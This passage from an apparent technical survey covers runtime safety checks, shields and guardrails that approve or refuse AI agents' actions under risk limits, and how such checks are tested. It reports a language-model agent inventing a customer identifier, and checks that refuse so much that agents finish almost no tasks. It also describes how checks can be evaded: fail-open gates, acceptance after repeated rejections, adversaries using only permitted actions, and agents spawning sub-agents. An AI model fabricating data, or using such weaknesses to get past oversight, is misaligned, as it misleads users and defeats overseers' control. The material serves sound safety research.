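| Proposal | Equal shares | Ledger | Value-based rule |
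|---|---|---|---|
| 25 actions with a 0.2% risk each | accept all | accept all | accept all |
| One action with a 1% risk, 24 harmless ones | refuse the first | accept, 4% left | accept, 4% left |
| Speeding up at d = 5, v = 3 | accept | accept | refuse |

### Why the ledger stays within the limit

Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, proves that a ledger works even if the agent adapts to everything it sees. Let Hᵢ be the event that the i-th approved action causes harm, and let aᵢ be the amount the check charges for that action. The proof needs two conditions:

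- Given everything that happened before the action, the probability of Hᵢ is at most aᵢ.
- The charges never add up to more than 5 per cent.

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Each of these probabilities is an average over possible histories, and in every history it is at most the charge. Therefore

P(any harm) ≤ Σ P(Hᵢ) ≤ average of Σ aᵢ ≤ 5 per cent.

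The risks may depend on each other, and nobody has to fix the number of actions in advance.

The ledger requires no assumptions about which actions the agent will propose later, but the check must be able to refuse them. Once the balance reaches zero, the check can approve only actions without risk, so at least one such action, such as a safe halt, must always be available. The car at d = 1, v = 4 has none, because all four of its actions carry a 100 per cent risk. A ledger that counts only the next step deducts nothing for the acceleration that leads there. To prevent this, the amount deducted for an action must include any later harm that the action makes unavoidable.

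The number of later actions can also grow if the agent creates other agents. Wang deducts from the ledger only when a new agent receives the authority to do something irreversible, so agents that work inside a secure sandbox use none of the balance. An agent can transfer part of its balance to the agents it creates, but it cannot copy the balance.

Without a ledger, the total risk depends on R, the average number of new agents with authority that each such agent creates. Suppose each agent independently causes harm with a small probability p. If R is below 1, the total risk is about p/(1 − R), so a risk of 0.1 per cent per agent becomes about 0.5 per cent at R = 0.8. If R is above 1, the number of agents may grow forever, and reducing p cannot bring the total risk below a certain minimum.

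A ledger can also lead a system to examine the wrong actions. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated tasks of 20 actions in which a system could run an action directly, verify it, try it in a sandbox or ask a person. The ledger added up each action's probability of failure multiplied by its severity, and the system scrutinised any action that would take the total over the limit. With the same amount of computing, 11.82 per cent of tasks had a serious side effect with the ledger and 7.02 per cent without it. Once the ledger was full, the system put its effort into checking low-risk actions late in the task, which left less for the dangerous ones.

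This does not contradict Wang's theorem, which limits harm but does not show how best to use a fixed amount of scrutiny. Zhang and colleagues also counted their best estimate of the risk against the limit, instead of an upper bound on the risk, so the first condition did not hold. The simulation used assumed values for how much each kind of scrutiny helps, and real tools may differ.

### Keeping enough for the safest continuation

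Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed the value-based rule. Let m(s) be the smallest probability of ever reaching a failure from state s, which is the risk if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. In a failure state, m is 1. If the current allowance is q, the check can approve action a when

Σ over s′ of P(s′, given s and a) × m(s′) ≤ q.

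Each possible next state then gets its own allowance, which must be at least m(s′). The weighted average of the new allowances must be at most q. A simple way to meet both requirements is to give each next state m(s′) plus the part of q the action left unused, up to a maximum of 1.

With this rule, at least one action always passes the check, because the safest action in s leaves an average risk of exactly m(s) and the allowance in s is at least m(s).

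The total also stays within the limit. The average allowance over all possible runs starts at 5 per cent and cannot rise from one step to the next. Every run that has failed has an allowance of 1, so if more than 5 per cent of runs had failed, the average would be above 5 per cent.

The rule assumes that at least one continuation has a low enough risk and that the check can force the agent to follow it. Baheri and Wei's worst-case recursion instead covers the riskiest continuation that a fixed permission list allows, so their check needs no running allowance.

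In the car example, the brakes again fall short one time in ten, independently each time. The worst-case list rules out 28 of the 218 proposals that would be safe with perfect brakes. With a full allowance of 5 per cent, the value-based rule allows 12 of these 28, because the car can still keep its risk at 1 per cent or less after each of them. It rejects the other 16 because they leave a risk of at least 10 per cent.

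Speeding up at d = 9, v = 3 is one of the 12. It leads to d = 5, v = 4, where m is only 0.1 per cent, and the car then brakes by 2. Under the simple division, the allowance falls to 4.9 per cent if the brakes work and rises to 5.9 per cent if they fall short. The allowance can rise after bad luck, unlike a ledger's balance, because it covers the risk still ahead and only its average has to stay within the limit.

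### Estimating the risk of an action

Both proofs require that the risk not be underestimated. An estimate that is right on average can still fail, because the agent selects which actions to propose. Wang describes a monitor that assigns every candidate the same average risk, although half are harmless and the other half have twice that risk. If the reported risk is 1 per cent and the agent proposes only actions from the riskier half, a ledger with a 5 per cent limit would allow five of them, and their actual total risk would be about 9.6 per cent.

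The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues therefore estimates an upper limit on the risk. It uses the data to compute a posterior, which gives a probability to each of many theories of how the world works. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. The estimate is the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts.

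Suppose three theories have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent and predict risks of 1, 4 and 50 per cent. With α = 0.2, the third theory drops out because 10 is less than 0.2 × 100, so the estimate is 4 per cent. With α = 0.05, all three remain and the estimate is 50 per cent.

The guarantee requires the true theory to be among the candidates. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never below the true risk. This guarantee covers every action at every step, so it holds for whichever action the agent selects, unless the agent knows something that is missing from the data.

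The total risk includes δ only once, but the risks of the approved actions still add up. If the guardrail accepts a risk of up to C for each action, the total over 25 actions is at most δ + 25C. To keep the total within 5 per cent, the designer could set δ to 1 per cent and either set C to 0.16 per cent or have the guardrail approve an action only if the estimated risks of all approved actions would still add up to no more than 4 per cent.

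### Deaths and rewards in the exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on their agent, which chooses among ten possibly explosive options. Each option has ten yes-or-no features, and the agent has to learn which of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of features adds to the payoff. The agent favours high payoffs, which also cause explosions. Episodes last up to 25 steps, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

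One guardrail used the true risk of each option, which a real guardrail would not have. It prevented nearly all deaths when C was small, but the agent died often when C was 10 per cent. Better estimates could not have solved this problem, because the risk figures were already exact.

The cautious guardrail's results depended strongly on α. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every option, so there were few deaths and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few options and the agent often died. Taking more risk increased the reward up to a point, but with C at 10 per cent, further risk made the agent die so early that it lost reward too. With α in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the risk over all theories.

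The formal guarantee is useful only for small, cautious values of α. With 1,024 equally likely answers, a 95 per cent guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. With large values of α, the estimate was usually too low for options that had a 50 per cent chance of exploding. It was too high mainly for less dangerous options, so counting how often the estimate was at least as high as the true risk would make the guardrail look safer than it is.

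### Adding harm that comes later

The example formula of Bengio and colleagues covers harm only up to the next state, so it would assign zero risk to the car speeding up at d = 5, v = 3. To include later harm, the designer has to replace the risk in the next state with the risk over the rest of the task. This again requires an assumption about later actions, such as that the agent will act as safely as possible.

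Using several theories makes that assumption harder to apply. Suppose a car approaches a fork in thick fog. One theory predicts a fallen tree on the left road, and the other predicts one on the right. Under each theory, one road is safe, so the smallest achievable risk is zero. The most cautious theory therefore also gives zero, even though the driver doesn't know which road to take.

The check therefore has to find one continuation that has a low risk under every remaining theory. The continuation can depend on what the agent observes along the way, so approaching the fork is safe if the fog will lift before the car gets there. Searching for this continuation takes more computation, and Bengio and colleagues already list finding the cautious theory quickly enough as an open problem.

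### From relative risk to a total limit

Shielding research has included later actions from the start, but its first probabilistic version did not limit the total risk. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, learned how the other moving agents behave in the game PAC-MAN and in a warehouse. They then computed the smallest achievable risk after each action. Their shield allows an action if

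δ × (risk after this action) ≤ (risk after the safest action).

Here δ sets how strict the shield is, from 0, which allows every action, to 1, which allows only the safest ones. Agents with the shield committed fewer violations and needed far fewer episodes to learn. Jansen and colleagues left rewards out of the safety model, which made it at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full model.

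Comparing each action with the safest one can make the shield too strict in one state and too lenient in another within the same task. With the unreliable brakes, the shield blocks the car from speeding up at d = 9, v = 3 for any δ above zero, because the alternatives have no risk. At d = 3, v = 4, a shield with δ = 0.1 allows both braking by 2, which has a 10 per cent risk, and braking by 1, which leads to a certain crash.

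Heck and colleagues show how the total risk can exceed any intended limit. In their example, the agent makes two choices, each between a harmless action and one with a 10 per cent risk, and then faces an unavoidable risk of 10 per cent. Each risky choice raises the smallest achievable risk from 10 to 19 per cent, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows both. An agent that takes both risky actions has a total risk of 27.1 per cent.

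Some refusals are provably unavoidable. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a certainly harmful one, and the limit is 50 per cent. An agent that would do harm in only one room stays within the limit, but an agent that would do harm in both exceeds it. When the agent proposes the harmful action, the check cannot determine which kind of agent it is, because that depends on what the agent would have done in the other room. For every limit strictly between 0 and 100 per cent, there is an example in which no check of this kind can enforce the limit without interfering with some agent that respects it.

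One solution is to decide in advance which room gets the allowance. Heck and colleagues' algorithm starts by permitting only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds actions that the agent proposed, provided that an agent that chose the worst permitted actions would still stay within the limit. It must not add them during an episode, because it would then permit the harmful action in whichever room the agent had entered, and the total risk would be 100 per cent.

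In the shields of Hamel-De le Court and co-workers, the agent divides the allowance before the coin toss by submitting, along with its action, an allowance for each possible next state. It can assign 100 per cent to one room and nothing to the other, which averages 50 per cent. Every agent that respects the limit has some division that stays within the allowance, so the shield can admit all of these agents and no others. A language-model agent that only sends tool calls submits no division, so the check has to divide the allowance itself and will refuse some agents that would have stayed within the limit.

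Hamel-De le Court and colleagues set risk limits between 0.1 and 5 per cent in their 2025 experiments. The largest task, a version of Pacman, had over 100,000 states even after they left the coins out of the safety model. The shielded agents stayed within the limit throughout training and earned more reward overall than agents trained with two standard methods for learning under constraints. The shielded agents learned more slowly where the direct route was too risky and they had to find a way around lava.

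These experiments assumed that the designer knows all the probabilities that matter for safety. Even then, the designer must not underestimate m. The usual iterative calculation approaches m from below, so stopping it early makes actions look safer than they are. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used an algorithm that also computes an upper bound on m. *ProSh* (2025) uses a similar allowance without a known model, but its conditions hold only approximately.

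In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate an interval for each unknown probability. They compute the risk of the safest continuation under the worst probabilities in these intervals, so a single continuation has to work for all the probabilities they contain, as at the fork in the fog. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every agent the shield allows stays within the risk limit.

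The tests used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair and an overall confidence of 95 per cent. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often missed the safety target with small and medium samples, although its agents earned high rewards. The shields that used intervals met the target and allowed more reward as the samples grew. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, which is too few to confirm that a shield meets a small risk limit, so the proof is stronger evidence than the measurements. In one version of Pacman, too few samples made the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

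## Testing the check for missed hazards and needless refusals

A designer has to test for both missed hazards and needless refusals, because a check can avoid the first error by refusing every action and the second by approving every action. The tests for missed hazards come first, because a low refusal rate is no use if the check is unsafe.

### An adversary limited to permitted actions

In an adversarial test, the tester writes or trains an agent that knows the check and tries to cause a failure using only actions that the check approves. The tester is looking for the worst that any agent could do with those actions, whereas an ordinary test run shows what one agent does with them.

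In the example of the car and the wall, the one-step check approves 227 proposals in the 62 states that are not doomed. Only nine of those proposals (4 per cent) lead to a doomed state, so random driving could miss the fault for some time. But an adversary can force a crash from 44 of the 62 states, including d = 6, v = 0.

If there are few enough states, Baheri and Wei's backward recursion finds the worst permitted agent exactly. Otherwise the tester has to search, and a search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists.

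The adversary should also attack the program around the check. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested language-model agents on airline and retail requests. After three rejections in a row, their system accepted the agent's last proposal so that the conversation could continue. This happened in fewer than 1.5 per cent of the checked episodes, but an adversary would trigger it every time. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, built small programs called gates that compare each database change with an airline's policy. If a gate crashes, the change goes through. Reddy and colleagues chose this default to avoid needless refusals, but it lets anyone who can crash a gate get past it.

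### Running the fallback from accepted states

After each approved action, the tester copies the resulting state, runs the fallback from the copy and checks whether the fallback reaches the terminal set. For a software agent, the copy can be a sandbox restored from a snapshot. The tester should do the most runs from states with little safety margin.

This test catches a mistake that normal driving may never reveal. Suppose a programmer writes the check to test whether gentle braking works from the car's current state instead of its next state. The check then approves all 220 proposals in the 55 states from which gentle braking works. Gentle braking no longer works after 30 of those proposals, but a careful driver might never need it.

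A check that can ask the agent for other proposals still needs a fallback, because all of them may be unsafe. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) tested a filter for neural networks that control a robot arm using camera images and an instruction. The filter simulates the next half-second of movement, and if this breaks a safety rule, it simulates other proposals from the same network. On one set of tasks, none of 64 proposals was safe in 43 per cent of the cases where the first proposal was unsafe.

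### Late overrides and wrong models

Suppose the car starts at rest at d = 12, the agent speeds up at every step, and the check uses hard braking as its fallback. The check approves four accelerations, which bring the car to d = 2 at speed 4. It refuses the fifth and brakes twice, and the car stops at d = 0. If the override arrives one step late, the fifth acceleration takes effect and the car crashes. The car also crashes if the override is on time but the brakes cut the speed by only 1 per step instead of 2. A check whose model included this brake fault would have refused the fourth acceleration.

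The tester should measure the delay when the check intervenes. Bolla's filter took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds on average when it predicted a movement was safe, and 5 to 8 seconds when it did not. The robot moved for only 0.25 seconds between decisions, so the filter could not run in real time on that hardware.

Perturbing the model means giving the check slightly wrong information while the simulated world stays the same. With an exact simulator as its model, Bolla's filter raised the share of episodes without a violation by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. When the object positions in its model were off by a median of 3.18 millimetres, the filter lost 70 per cent of this gain on one set of tasks and 34 per cent on another.

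Part of the loss occurred because the filter had stopped flagging violations. One rule forbids moving certain objects by more than 5 millimetres. If the model wrongly places an object past that limit, the rule already looks broken, and the filter can't flag a new violation. A camera-based estimator had a median error of only 0.56 millimetres on objects the robot was not supposed to touch. But it made far larger errors on the objects being handled, and a rule already looked broken at 25 per cent of decisions. Testers should therefore look at the largest errors as well as the median.

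A filter's performance under one kind of perturbation is a poor guide to its performance under others. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (Ghosh, Sow and Zhang, 2026) compared several filters on a simulated humanoid robot. One filter, which pushes the robot away from obstacles as if they repelled it, got much worse when the distances were noisy but had the fewest collisions when they were out of date.

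The filters' ranking also changed with the number of obstacles. With 5, 15 and 30 obstacles, the robot spent 0, 35 and 106 time steps in collision when using a filter based on barrier functions. With a sliding-mode filter, which steers the robot away when it reaches a safety boundary, it spent 0, 168 and 96. Ghosh and colleagues tested only one task, so these results do not establish which filter is better.

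### Signs of a fault

Many faults show up in the log before they cause a crash:

| Sign | What the log shows | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| No plan found | The planner uses its stored plan several times in a row | The model omits an obstacle or push, or the terminal set is not invariant |
| No permitted action left | The check refuses every action in a state | An earlier approval led to a doomed state |
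| Rapid switching | Control passes between agent and fallback at almost every step | There is no minimum time before control returns, or overrides arrive late |
| Silence | Refusals stop while the safety margin shrinks | The check has the wrong state |
| Stuck but safe | Refusals continue and the task does not advance | The fallback keeps undoing progress, or the test for approval is too strict |

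The log has to count how often each filter finds no action it can allow. Ghosh and colleagues saw repeated "No Solution" messages in some runs but did not measure how often they occurred, so we can't tell which filter had this problem most often.

A test that only looks for crashes cannot detect an agent that is safe but stuck. *SiLR* (2026) describes an agent that has to bring a power grid back within its limits. A gate that approved only actions leading straight to a fully recovered grid was safe, but it blocked every repair that needed more than one action. The two robots that kept retreating to the pocket in the hallway experiment by Kim and colleagues were also safe but stuck. The tester needs a measure of progress to detect this problem, such as the distance to the goal or the number of steps left.

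### Four measures of conservatism

The share of safe states accepted is the number of states from which the check can keep the system safe, divided by the number in the viability kernel. It does not measure how much the agent may do in those states. The two-step planner gets a perfect score because it has a plan from all 62 of the car's safe states, yet it never lets the car exceed speed 2.

The intervention rate is the share of the agent's proposals that the check changes or refuses during a run. It is easy to measure, but it depends on the agent and counts necessary and needless refusals together. Reddy and colleagues told them apart by auditing each gate. All 161 of one gate's refusals were correct, but only 5 per cent of another's were. A single intervention rate across all the gates would have hidden this difference.

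The share of state-action pairs forbidden doesn't depend on the agent. For the car, even the best check forbids 30 of 248 pairs, or 12 per cent, and all of these refusals are necessary. But the measure counts every pair equally, so it doesn't show how much the refusals hinder the agent. If a check also stopped a parked car from starting, it would forbid only 12 more pairs, about 5.5 per cent of the safe ones, but a parked car could never move. In Baheri and Wei's grid, by contrast, the list forbade half of the pairs without hindering a competent agent.

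The rate of safe task completion is the share of all tasks that the agent finishes without a violation. This measure is closest to what an owner wants to know, but a low rate can mean that the agent is incompetent, or that the check refuses too many actions or misses violations. The tester should therefore also run the same tasks without the check, and report separately how often the agent finishes a task after a refusal.

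*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports violations, deliveries, compliant deliveries after a refusal, and overhead. In its main experiment, enforcement added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning. In a smaller test with a language model, enforcement also made the agent achieve less in some episodes that would never have broken the policy.

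### Deciding whether a refusal was needless

The kernel is unknown for most systems, so the tester cannot look up which proposals were safe. Instead, they can search for a safe continuation after each refused action. If they find one that the system could enforce, the refusal was needless.

If they find none, the search may have been too short. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) gives a rule for how many random continuations to try:

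N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + 1).

If all N randomly drawn continuations are unsafe, then with confidence 1 − β, the chance of drawing a safe one is at most ε. For ε = 1 per cent and β = 0.1 per cent, N is 1,582. The rule cannot rule out a safe continuation that random sampling rarely finds. At d = 2, v = 4, only one of the 16 two-step sequences stops the car, and 20 random draws would miss it 28 per cent of the time.

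### Separating the causes of refusals

The car's exact counts show how much each assumption costs when the brakes work perfectly:

| Check | Safe states lost, out of 62 | Safe proposals refused, out of 218 | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking as fallback | 0 | 0 | none |
| Gentle braking as fallback | 7 | 22 (10%) | weak fallback |
| Two-step plans that end at rest | 0 | 48 (22%) | short plans |
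| One-step plans that end at rest | 23 | 140 (64%) | short plans |
| Any later action, for three steps | 47 | 164 (75%) | ignores its own later refusals |
| Any later action, without a time limit | 62 | 218 (100%) | ignores its own later refusals |

Depending on the cause of the error, the designer needs to change the fallback, the length of the plans, the terminal set, or whether the check counts on its own later refusals.

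In a real system, the tester can replace one assumption at a time and rerun the check on the same proposals. This can miss causes that overlap. For the car, a pessimistic model with unreliable brakes rules out the same seven states as a fallback that brakes gently. If a check uses both, changing only one recovers none of these states, and changing both recovers all seven. So the tester should try changing assumptions in pairs before concluding that one has no effect.

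### Refusals caused by missing information

A check may also refuse safe actions because it lacks the information to distinguish them from dangerous ones. Suppose the car's check receives the distance and the proposed action but not the speed. At d = 5, it has to give one answer for all five possible speeds:

| Proposed action at d = 5 | Speeds at which it is safe | Speeds at which it is a hazard | Answer that misses no hazard |
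|---|---|---|---|
| Brake by 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | accept |
| Brake by 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | accept |
| Hold the speed | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | refuse |
| Speed up | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | refuse |

The table has 17 safe cases. A check that accepts no hazard must refuse the last two rows, which contain 4 + 3 = 7 of those safe cases.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) turns this into a general measure. It groups recorded cases with similar situations and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe cases whose cell also contains a hazard. In the table, each row is a cell and the overlap is 7/17, or 41 per cent.

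They prove that the overlap is a lower limit on the share of safe cases refused. Let cell j contain aⱼ safe cases and bⱼ hazards, and suppose the check gives one answer per cell. If it accepts no recorded hazard, it must refuse every cell in which bⱼ is at least 1. It therefore refuses at least the safe cases in those cells, and the sum of aⱼ over those cells divided by the total number of safe cases is the overlap. A check that refuses only those cells reaches this limit, so no higher limit holds.

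Over the car's 62 safe states, a check given the distance but not the speed must refuse at least 41 of the 218 safe proposals, or 19 per cent. One given the speed but not the distance must refuse 117, or 54 per cent. Adding a sensor for the missing speed or distance can reduce these numbers, but a better fallback or a longer plan cannot.

### Three encoders compared

Mootz and colleagues developed the measure for filters that work from camera images. A neural network called an encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the latent, and the filter receives only the latent. If the encoder leaves an obstacle out of the latent, the filter cannot react to it.

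The test used a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze. A block stood in a random place, and only the camera images showed where. An action counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or the braking that followed. When the filter refused an action, the ball braked.

They compared three encoders. One belonged to a world model trained without safety labels, another to a world model trained with them, and the third was a separate network trained on the safety labels alone. They set each filter's threshold so that it should accept a hazard with a probability of at most 2 per cent:

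| Measure | World model | World model with safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Stopped short of a reachable goal | 61% | 68% | 22% |

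Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent of the reachable goals, but 37 per cent of all episodes ended with the ball against a wall and 11 per cent with it against the block. With the separate encoder, wall contacts fell to 6 per cent and block contacts to 1 per cent. The ball touched walls even less with the other two filters, mainly because it often stopped before it had moved far.

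The filters refused far fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests because they used trained classifiers, which can give different answers for cases in the same cell. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. Mootz and colleagues divided the latents into 100 groups and the actions into nine. With 200 groups of latents, the separate encoder's overlap fell to 37 per cent, and if every recorded case had its own cell, the overlap would be zero. The measure is therefore useful only for comparing encoders at the same cell size, and only when the differences are large. For example, the world model with safety labels had a slightly lower overlap than the one without, but its filter refused slightly more safe actions.

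The 2 per cent limit applies to each hazardous proposal, so the risk over a whole run can be higher. If an agent proposes a hazard at each of 60 steps, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of being missed, the chance that at least one gets through is about 70 per cent. An adversary could raise that chance by choosing hazards involving the block, because the first filter accepted 15.3 per cent of those. The limit also assumes that hazards resemble those in the calibration data, which came from random actions. Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to a planner's own proposals for later work.

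A filter can also have enough information to detect danger but not enough to choose a safe replacement. Bolla trained networks to predict violations and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across many situations, a network given only the current state scored 0.864, as high as any that also received the proposed movement. When the networks that received the movement ranked 16 candidate movements in the same situation, they scored only 0.551 to 0.560. If a check also picks the replacement, the tester should score that choice separately.

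### Blocked actions and unfinished tasks

In an often-cited result for language-model agents, a check intercepted up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks safely in most settings. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report this result in their August survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, and give it their lowest certainty rating because it comes from a single study, by Sah and colleagues.

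That study compared agents with and without a check that knew the domain's policy. The check was the same language model as the agent, with a different prompt:

| Model and tasks | Completed without check | Completed safely without check | Completed with check | Completed safely with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
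| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was close to zero without the check and the same or slightly higher with it in all four settings. Dantas and colleagues list the finding as evidence that enforcement reduces safe completion, but these figures do not support that claim.

The check intercepted 94 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant proposals on the retail tasks. Yet across all the systems tested, 93.7 per cent of that model's retail episodes contained a made-up identifier or a similar violation. In one unchecked episode, a customer refused to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted it. Sah and colleagues note that a text-only check has difficulty identifying whether an identifier came from the customer or the database. They propose a program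 that traces each identifier to its source.

Refusals explain only a small part of the failures. Agents finished 21.3 per cent of the episodes that had no refusals or tool errors and 18.7 per cent of those that had refusals but no tool errors. The planning and checking multiplied the number of tokens processed by 2.0 to 2.8.

Nguyen, in *VerAct*, got a very different result by having a symbolic program check the actions that a language model proposes. Over 28,080 episodes with four language models, the agents succeeded in 80.1 per cent and never broke a constraint. With guardrails made of generated code, the success rate was only 15.4 per cent. Having the language models verify their own actions reduced performance by 41 per cent, mostly because they confused the order of events or made arithmetic errors. The two studies used different tasks, so the gap between 80.1 and 5 per cent doesn't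 measure the benefit of a symbolic check. But the result shows that strict enforcement can leave most tasks achievable, at least when a program can calculate whether an action breaks the rules, as it can with dose limits and spending limits.

An agent can also avoid violations by completing almost none of its work. In He and colleagues' experiments with Soteria, GPT-5.4-mini without a guardrail avoided violations in 41.9 per cent of the longer jobs and completed 11.6 per cent. With the rule monitor AgentSpec, it avoided violations in 93.0 per cent but completed only 2.3 per cent, none of them safely.

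Blocking an unsafe action can raise task completion if the action would have ruined the task. Reddy and colleagues found that 78 per cent of a small agent's failures on airline tasks were wrong changes to the database that produced no error message. Their gates raised the agent's success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. On the tasks where a gate intervened, success rose from 13.8 to only 33.1 per cent. The gates helped little on retail tasks, where the tools already rejected forbidden changes.

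How well an agent recovers from a refusal depends on the model. In *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro completed nearly all its tasks when the system only blocked actions, while some other models improved substantially when the system also pointed them to a permitted alternative. Newer models also do much better under strict scoring. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) counts a case as a success only if the agent meets every requirement, including establishing the necessary facts before each consequential action. The best combination it tested, Claude-5 in Claude Code, succeeded in 67.2 per cent of cases.
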